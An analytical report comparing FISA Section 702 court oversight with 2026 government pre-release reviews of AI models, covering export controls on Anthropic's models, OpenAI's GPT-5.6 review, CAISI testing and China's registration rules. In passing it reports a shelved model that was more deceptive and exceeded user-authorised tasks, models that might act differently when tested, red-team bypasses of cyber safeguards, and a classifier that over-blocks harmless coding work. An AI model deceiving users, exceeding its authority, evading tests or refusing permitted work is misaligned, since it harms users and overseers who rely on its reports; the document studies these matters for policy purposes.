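| FBI kept messages past their deletion date | Some time after a coding error in November 2020 | September 2024 |
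| FBI searched for Americans through an unrecorded filter | Not known | September 2024 |

The court learned of all five from the government. Justice Department lawyers and the agencies' own inspectors and compliance staff look for violations and report them, and the judge can then demand explanations. This reporting is valuable, since the government supplied the evidence that led to its defeats in 2009, 2011 and 2018. But as with individual applications, the judges cannot find violations that the agencies miss or are slow to report.

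A judge could not have found the FBI's deletion error by reading the rules. The rules required the FBI to delete old messages, but a software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records that the FBI wrongly kept 72,391,011 items, some of them collected under individual FISA orders. Staff opened 130,514 of these after they should have been deleted, and shared information from them 193 times.

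Even the reporting system can break down. The NSA must report within five business days if it learns that a target is in the United States or is an American. In August 2024 it began moving to new software for these reports. Late reports rose from 63 in the three months to August to 889 in the next three. The government told the court that the reports were late but that the software change had not caused more targeting mistakes.

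### Two decisions in early 2025

In April 2024 Congress expanded FISA's definition of foreign intelligence to include information about international drug trafficking. The government then asked the court for a new certification devoted to drug trafficking. On 20 February 2025 the judge refused to approve it, because the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and sharing the collected messages did not protect Americans well enough.

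The problem was that the agencies' rules incorporated FISA's definition of foreign intelligence without spelling out its stricter test for information about Americans or explaining how to apply it. Information about a foreigner counts if it "relates to" the country's ability to protect itself against a listed threat, but information about an American must be "necessary" to that ability. Suppose a foreign drug dealer writes to an American cousin about a family wedding and a debt. An analyst who overlooked the word "necessary" might run a search on the cousin merely because the debt could have something to do with drugs.

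The government argued that its staff already knew the difference. The judge was not satisfied, because the new certification would let the NSA target minor figures in the drug trade who had no link to a foreign government or terrorist group. Such people would probably exchange many irrelevant messages with Americans, and some of these would contain evidence of ordinary drug crimes. The judge suggested adding the stricter test, with practical guidance, and broader restrictions on passing evidence of drug crimes to the police.

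The agencies changed their rules, and the court approved the certification on 9 April, 48 days after refusing it. ODNI (2025) said the refusal rested on "narrow grounds", which is a fair description of its effect on collection. The judge had accepted the government's broad view of whom it could target, and the changes affected what the NSA and CIA could do with messages about Americans. The FBI could give technical help but could not use the messages in its own investigations.

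On 18 March, between the refusal and the approval, the same judge renewed the three older certifications, on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments, although their rules also failed to spell out the stricter test for Americans. The judge approved them because their targets had to be connected to a foreign government, a terrorist group or certain other activities, which made irrelevant information about Americans less likely. The government could add the missing language to these rules too, but the court did not require it.

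The court attached 18 requirements to the renewal, many carried over from earlier years. The FBI had to keep reporting how often it searched for Americans and how often it mislabelled such searches. It also had to explain why it had failed to train some of the staff who could see raw messages, and report every 90 days until it finished the training. Other requirements covered the late NSA reports and the undeleted messages. Most of the requirements gave the judge more information and did not directly limit the surveillance.

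### Do outside lawyers change the result?

In 2009 and 2011, the court ruled against the government without anyone arguing the other side. It did not yet have its panel of outside lawyers, known as *amici curiae*. Since April 2024, it has had to appoint at least one of them for every Section 702 review, unless it finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, and the court never used either exception. The court received 352 applications outside Section 702 that year, so outside lawyers took part in very little of its ordinary work.

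The outside lawyers' arguments have had mixed success. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department official, argued that the rules for FBI searches violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The judge disagreed, but ordered the FBI to report when a search for evidence of ordinary crime turned up an American's messages. In 2018 the outside lawyers proposed that FBI staff write down their reasons before reading Americans' messages, and Boasberg adopted the idea. By then the government had reported the mass searches, so the lawyers could cite violations as well as legal theory.

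Jeffress and another lawyer, Kirby Mayo, advised the court on both of the 2025 decisions. They urged the judge to give the words of the drug provision their ordinary meaning, but the judge accepted the government's broader reading for choosing targets. On the older certifications, they conceded that the rules were lawful under the court's precedents. It is unclear how much they contributed to the February refusal. The judge chose the questions they were to answer, which is useful but limits what an outside lawyer is likely to uncover.

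An opponent who represents a client can contest surveillance more forcefully. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent US resident arrested in 2011, challenged the use of Section 702 in his criminal case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the stored messages for information about someone in the United States required its own Fourth Amendment analysis. A trial judge then found that the FBI's searches had violated the amendment, as the ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order* reports, but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

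The FISC instead asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, and does not require every search for information about an American to pass a separate constitutional test. Safeguards elsewhere in the programme can therefore more easily make up for a doubtful search. A defendant's lawyer has every reason to focus on the one search that affected the client. But few people get the chance to challenge a search this way, because the government must first prosecute them and disclose that it used the surveillance.

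### Do FBI searches follow the rules now?

The FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans far less often in 2025 than in 2022 or 2023. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives 119,383 searches in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. It also reports that 98.9% of the searches for Americans that the Justice Department reviewed followed the rules. If that rate held for all of 2025, about 80 of that year's searches broke the rules.

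The court has seen similar figures. The share of reviewed searches that broke the main rule was 1.8% in its April 2023 opinion, 4.2% in April 2024, 1.1% in September 2024 and 0.9% (171 of 19,364) in March 2025. These rates don't form a clean trend, because the department reviewed different field offices each time. In the March 2025 figures, one office ran only 396 of the reviewed searches but 46 of the 171 improper ones.

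Some changes did reduce risky searches. Since FBI staff have needed a lawyer's approval to run many searches at once, the number of such batches has fallen from 51 in the spring of 2022 to five in the autumn of 2024. Targeting also appears accurate. A staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that agencies followed the targeting rules more than 99.8% of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026).

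However, these figures cover only what the FBI recorded as searches. One FBI system had a filter that listed the people in contact with a target and let staff select a name to read that person's messages. The FBI had not treated selecting a name as a search, but the Justice Department concluded in February 2025 that it was one. The FBI switched the filter off, but the department had no historical data to check whether staff had followed the rules when using it.

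In March 2026 the court renewed the programme again but objected to similar tools at several agencies. It ordered the agencies to redesign them to follow the rules on searching for Americans, The American Prospect reported, citing The New York Times. The Justice Department is appealing, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Brennan Center argues that the number of searches and the compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unreliable. It is right that the figures are incomplete, but the size of the gap depends on how often staff used the filters, which may be impossible to reconstruct for the tool that the FBI switched off.

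The public still cannot read the March 2026 opinion. Senator Ron Wyden told his colleagues in a letter that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the opinion by 15 May, in time for the debate on renewing Section 702, but the government did not. The 180-day deadline for reviewing what it could declassify passed in September, and the order was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

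Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because existing orders remain valid until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The Brennan Center calculates that the March approval lasts until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. In a similar dispute in 2008, Yahoo refused to hand over data after an earlier law expired, and the court ordered it to comply (Brennan Center).

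In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill. Before Congress restores the law, civil liberties groups want it to require a warrant or other court order for searches for information about Americans. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need individual FISA orders for this surveillance after March. The court handles only a few hundred applications a year, so it could not rule on hundreds of thousands of targets one by one. Many of those targets would also not qualify for an individual order, because the government could not show that they were foreign powers or their agents.

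### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada has a single reviewer for some of its broadest intelligence powers. Since 2019, the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, has had to approve certain ministerial decisions before they take effect. Many of these decisions concern the Communications Security Establishment, which intercepts foreign communications and defends computer networks. One authorisation can cover a whole class of its activities for up to a year. The Commissioner also reviews decisions about the datasets that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service may collect or keep.

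The Commissioner asks whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable and normally has 30 days to decide. Unlike the British commissioners, the Commissioner must give written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and the office publishes them in redacted form. Canadian commissioners have also approved some authorisations only in part, rejecting an activity that the minister had not properly justified, whereas the Dutch committee would have to refuse the whole request.

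The Commissioner makes only a few decisions a year, which leaves time to study each one but makes any refusal rate hard to interpret. In a year with twelve decisions, one partial approval would be 8% of the total and two would be 17%. The Commissioner works from the information the minister had, without an opposing lawyer, so an omission could mislead both of them, as happened with MI5. The minister can also extend many of the Establishment's authorisations for up to another year without asking the Commissioner again.

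### Why programmes attract more changes

The FISC modified its orders on all three of the Section 702 certifications it decided in 2024, whereas it changed or refused 26% of ordinary surveillance and search applications. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the three certifications probably shared one set of rules and one ruling, and the official count treats a new reporting requirement as a modification. A longer document is also more likely to be changed, even if the judge is no stricter. If a judge had a 2% chance of changing each provision, independently of the others, an application with five provisions would have a 10% chance of at least one change, and a set of rules with 100 provisions would have an 87% chance.

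Programmes also raise more legal questions. In an ordinary application, the judge usually decides whether the facts about one person meet a familiar test, and may need only to ask for another fact. For the drug certification, the judge had to interpret a new statute and decide how it would affect large numbers of Americans. Programmes would therefore be likely to have a higher rate of changes even if judges spent no more time on them and never published their reasons.

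The court does seem to review new proposals more closely. In April 2022 it devoted about 40 pages to a classified form of collection, probably the new proposal mentioned in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022). In 2025 it renewed that collection in a footnote, relying on its earlier reasons. This is sensible if nothing has changed, but it can leave a mistake in the original analysis uncorrected for years. The omission in the older certifications' search rules was discovered only when the government wanted to use similar rules for drug trafficking.

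A small caseload gives the judge time to write a long opinion, from which the agencies can learn exactly what to fix. In February 2025 the judge told them what was missing, and they supplied it within weeks. But the court had also written long opinions approving earlier rules with the same omission, so time and written reasons were not enough to catch it. The court noticed it only when a broader programme made its consequences harder to ignore.

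The judge could also refuse the drug certification without interrupting any surveillance, because collection had not begun. Renewals are harder to refuse. An NSA system was searching Section 702 data with identifiers the agency had selected under Executive Order 12333, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. In September 2024 the court told the government to say whether it could suspend these searches if it had not finished investigating them by October. The government replied that suspending them would "significantly degrade" the NSA's intelligence, and later concluded that the searches were lawful. In March 2025 the judge found that the government had not fully supported that conclusion, but renewed the programme and gave the government until 1 May to explain.

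## What have government reviews of AI releases changed so far?

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models three days after launching them. It also asked OpenAI to limit a third release to a small group of customers. By 9 July the public could use OpenAI's models and one of Anthropic's. Anthropic had added a stricter safeguard before then, but neither OpenAI nor the government has explained what the review changed in OpenAI's models. China has reviewed public AI services before launch since 2023. Its regulator publishes the names of the services it registers, but not those it rejects.

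### What Executive Order 14409 offers

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would receive the model early.

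Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the public could wait longer. Lobbying reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

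The order does not provide for a decision when the 30 days end. If officials found that a model could help criminals break into hospital computers, they could warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to stop the release. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement. That disclaimer does not affect any powers officials have under other laws. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. By then the Commerce Department had shown that it could apply export law to a developer.

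### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Officials could therefore have objected before the launch, but no public account suggests that they did.

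The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and Anthropic wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence.

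The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

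An ordinary application for an export licence goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Commerce could thus stop a product with less review inside government than an ordinary export application receives.

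On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what the company had needed to do. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Quartz (2026) reported that on 9 July only a narrow set of American organisations could still use Mythos 5.

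The clearest change to the product was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious failures, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of the company's promises were conditions for lifting the controls. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

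The review therefore changed what Anthropic did, but it is harder to establish whether the review made anyone safer. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including a competitor's, and found that they could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding because it wanted its product back. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risk that other public models didn't pose, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

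The government has not published the evidence that would answer them. Kessler testified that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, is responsible for assessing models. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view accurately, it is hard to reconcile with withdrawing the model. But the researchers may have tested the old safeguards only after the letter went out, and even strong safeguards can be too weak for a model that is very good at hacking.

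Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a failure had to be to justify restricting a model. Lutnick had no published test comparable to probable cause. Anthropic argued that no company could release a model if one narrow way around a safeguard were enough to withdraw it, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every such attempt. A person familiar with the episode told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that an agreed scale of severity might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a failure by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is for others to find.

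Without published reasons, outsiders also cannot tell whether politics played a part. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military use of its models. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks after the June letter makes it less likely that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic, but does not rule it out.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

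OpenAI had been showing the government its three GPT-5.6 models for about a month before launching them on 26 June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The release began with around 20 companies.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of preview partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the preview, at the government's request, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios and the Associated Press reported that the government had approved the participants. Merely sharing the names would be notification, but if officials could strike a name from the list, they had prior approval over customers, a power the June order does not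 give them.

CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz, Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. He named Lutnick, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director as the officials involved. None of them appears to have said publicly what the concerns were. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted access.

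Two days earlier, when OpenAI announced the launch date, it was still unclear whether the company had changed the models during the review. OpenAI did not answer a request for more information, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, describes much stricter safeguards. The safeguards on Sol, the most capable model, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models. But OpenAI had already called its safeguards its most robust to date on 26 June, and four private testing firms had started work on 3 June. The American review therefore can't be credited with all of these changes, and outsiders can't tell whether it led to any of them.

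The best-documented changes followed tests by a different government's agency, the UK AI Security Institute. In each of several rounds, the institute found ways to defeat OpenAI's cyber protections across many kinds of request, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the problems the institute reported, and published an account of the process. The institute warned that it expected further testing to find similar problems, but it had no power to delay the launch, and OpenAI went ahead.

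The two American decisions are hard to reconcile. The Commerce Department's controls took Fable 5 off the market over a weakness that Anthropic described as narrow, when no tester had found a broad one. Two weeks later OpenAI began releasing models after British testers had repeatedly found broad weaknesses in the models' safeguards. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported weaknesses before the public launch, and it judged Sol better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Without a published standard, though, the next developer cannot tell from these cases what it has to do to pass.

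### Did the government approve the releases?

Officials have given contradictory accounts of whether the government approves releases. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release a model. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had approved the wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

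If the government makes no decision, a developer has nothing to appeal and there is no refusal to count. The Administrative Office of the US Courts counts draft surveillance applications that the government changes or abandons because of the court, but nobody counts the AI releases that developers change or abandon because of a government review.

Whether a company can refuse also matters. The administration calls its review voluntary, but OpenAI agreed to the limited preview two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter had taken a competitor's models off the market. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI complied but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". This looks like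 anticipatory compliance, although the government's request makes it easier to see than a decision a company makes entirely on its own.

Officials can also use the power to withhold a release for other purposes. Quartz reported that, at the time of the launch, Altman confirmed OpenAI was still talking with the administration about a possible government stake in the company. No evidence connects those talks with the review. But if the government owned part of a developer, it would be reviewing products that affect the value of its own investment, while a warrant judge has no financial interest in the police force.

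### A framework the public cannot read

The June order gave the agencies until 1 August to finish the framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials also declined to say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

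Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tasks in the NSA's test would help developers train models to score well on it, or to hide the models' abilities. That doesn't justify secrecy about which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts or what a company can do if it disagrees. The American surveillance court, for example, keeps the names of surveillance targets secret but publishes its rules of procedure.

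Large developers have an advantage under this arrangement because they have read the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the document published. The framework apparently covers only closed models, so open-source developers may not need to follow it, but they cannot be sure without seeing it.

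Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, asked for the records in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Protect Democracy (2026) stated in a declaration to the court that neither the export control bureau nor the Treasury had acknowledged its requests when it filed the suit.

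The White House science office then handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus published some of them. They show almost nothing except that two senior White House technology officials took part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group expected to agree a schedule for further records soon. On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

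Developers have kept releasing models since then, including Meta's Muse Wonder in October and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By early December, no government refusal, condition or delay affecting a release after July appears to have become public. That is weak evidence that the government imposed none. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 attracted attention because OpenAI announced them. If a developer agreed to remove a feature or wait two weeks before announcing its model, the public would see no sign of it, and officials have no duty to report it under a secret framework.

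### What government testers have found

CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements provide for evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so its staff can measure what the models can do when they don't refuse.

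The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their effect. One evaluation might take an afternoon and another two months, and several could concern the same model. The Congressional Research Service noted that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 40 evaluations found a problem, or how often a developer fixed it.

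A few fixes are on record because developers described them. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that month that tests by CAISI and the British institute had led it to strengthen its safeguards. These were real improvements, and they did not require the power to refuse a release. But companies choose what to disclose, and a developer would be unlikely to publicize a flaw it had declined to fix.

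The centre is also small for the work it now has. Its operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's plans, according to Axios. If several developers submit models in the same month, CAISI will have to choose between shallower tests and longer delays. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer can release its model before testing ends, so CAISI will be under pressure to run shallower tests unless officials threaten to use export law again.

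### OpenAI shelves its own model

The only known outright rejection of a frontier model by a reviewer in 2026 happened inside a company. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

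Jain's team is part of the applicant, so this was not prior approval. Like the Justice Department's decision not to send the Wen Ho Lee application to court, it would not appear in a government count of refusals.

OpenAI also gave a reason, unlike the Commerce Department in its first letter to Anthropic. But the reason was general, and outsiders could not compare the test results with the company's standard. OpenAI could lower that standard next time, perhaps because a competitor was about to release a better model, and outsiders would not notice.

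The internal review may have worked here because of the kind of defect involved. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold it back. A model that is very good at breaking into computers can still serve its paying customers well, and most of the harm would fall on other people. A developer's own reviewers are therefore under more pressure to approve a model that is good at hacking than one that deceives its users.

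The government's review might not have caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. The June order requires a test of cyber capabilities, and a model that deceived its users but stayed below the test's threshold would not count as a covered model. CAISI's agreements allow wider testing, but it is unclear whether its staff had examined Astra.

Fear of the government may have contributed to the decision, since OpenAI had learned in June what a difficult review involved and might have preferred to withdraw the model quietly. But no public evidence favors that explanation over the simpler one that the model did badly in its tests. OpenAI wrote in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, so its reviewers may have affected other models besides GPT-6.1 Astra.

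### China's registration system

China requires something closer to a licence. Rules that took effect in August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The registration is legally a filing, but companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch.

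The company first tests its own service. A technical standard published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that threatens the state or violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it tests the service on a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

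Any developer can satisfy a safety reviewer by making its model refuse more. When Fable 5 returned, for example, it had a classifier that blocked more of programmers' harmless work. The Chinese standard limits this, at least on paper, by making excessive refusal a reason to fail, but the American reviews have no published equivalent.

The company sends its test questions, results and lists of blocked words to the regulator's provincial office, and gives it access to the service. Officials there try out the service and pass the file to the national office, which reviews it again. If the service gives a forbidden answer, for example about a political leader, the company has to adjust the service and resubmit.

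Published accounts of this process are mostly anecdotes. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 on a company in Hangzhou whose model failed the first time for reasons its staff did not understand. They asked other companies for advice, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. Baidu, one of the first companies to obtain approval, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August. The rules came into force only that month, so the review did not cause all of this wait.

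The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, or about 30 a month during 2025. Local offices separately registered several hundred applications that use models others had already registered. These counts are not comparable with the handful of American cases, because most of the services are far from the frontier and one company can register several.

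China's official lists name registered services and their companies but omit refusals, withdrawals and the number of applicants, so outsiders cannot calculate even an approval rate. Anecdotes suggest that many companies change their models before they pass, which would make the system a real constraint. But much of what it constrains is political speech, and stopping a service from saying something about a Chinese leader does not show that the system would detect a model capable of designing a biological weapon.

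### Outcomes so far

The table includes OpenAI's internal decision for comparison. "None known" means that no public report has established the outcome, not that it never happened.

| Case | Approval | Modification | Delay or interruption | Refusal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Controls lifted on 30 June | New classifier and promises to the government | Offline for 19 days, after launch | Temporary ban on foreign access without a licence | The government's own assessment of the risk |
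| Mythos 5 | Limited use from 26 June, controls lifted on 30 June | Fewer customers at first | At least 14 days offline | Temporary ban on foreign access without a licence | When all the earlier partners regained access |
| GPT-5.6 | Reported by the press, denied by the White House | About 20 customers at first | 13 days before public launch | None known | Whether the American review changed the models or safeguards |
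| US releases from August to early December | None known | None known | None known | None known | Which models officials reviewed, and on what terms |
| CAISI's first 40 or more evaluations | CAISI does not license models | A few fixes described by developers | GPT-5.6 was a later case; no earlier delay known | No power of its own to refuse | Most findings and what developers did about them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, reviewed by OpenAI | None | None known | October release cancelled | Yes, by the developer | The test results and the standard for passing |
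| China's registration system | More than 600 services by November 2025 | Some companies revise and resubmit | Months in reported cases | Not published | Number of applicants, refusals and withdrawals |

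## Which lessons from warrants carry over to AI licensing?

Surveillance reviewers made some of their worst mistakes because an applicant left out something important and they had no way to check. AI reviewers would face the same problem, since a developer knows far more about its model than any outsider. The analogy is weaker for the decision itself, because a judge decides whether known facts justify monitoring a particular person, while an AI reviewer would have to predict how a product will behave once millions of people use it.

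Advocates of AI licensing more often cite the regulation of aircraft and drugs than warrants. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends a similar approval requirement, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the burden of proof on the developer.

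Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argued that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. But they thought regulators could overcome some of these problems as tests improved and they learned from other AI rules.

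### Tests can miss what users find

A developer's claim that its model will not help anyone break into a hospital's computers is harder to check than an FBI agent's statements about a suspect, which an auditor can compare with the file. The developer's claim is a prediction, and testers can try thousands of requests and still miss one that works, as the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards showed. The AI Now Institute (2024) doubted that a regulator could identify in advance every harm a general-purpose model might cause, and thought FDA-style review would suit particular uses of AI better.

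This is a good reason not to certify any model as safe in general, but a reviewer can still look for a few specific dangers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. Some of these dangers are still hard to test for. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control.

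Reviewers of an AI model can run it themselves, which gives them an advantage over a judge, who cannot personally check whether a suspect uses a particular phone. The advantage shrinks if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which could mislead the developer as well as the reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes four levels of assurance, ranging from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

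### A few powerful applicants

Intelligence services complain about strict reviewers, and the Dutch services got some of their rules loosened. AI developers can lobby too, and can also sue the regulator or tell customers that officials are holding back a useful product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment does not rule out regulation, but that administrative law also limits what an agency can do. The government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model.

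Lawsuits over licenses would be as one-sided as appeals from the FISC. A developer would challenge a refusal, but few people would have the knowledge or legal standing to challenge an approval, so officials could avoid most lawsuits by approving. Unlike the FBI when it seeks wiretap orders, AI developers have competitors, who might partly correct this imbalance. The report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. Such evidence can be useful even if the competitor's motive is commercial.

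The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that licences would leave a handful of companies in control of the most advanced models, and that a flaw in one model could then affect thousands of products. They saw the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. When Anthropic called for stricter rules in June 2026, Axios predicted a similar accusation in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

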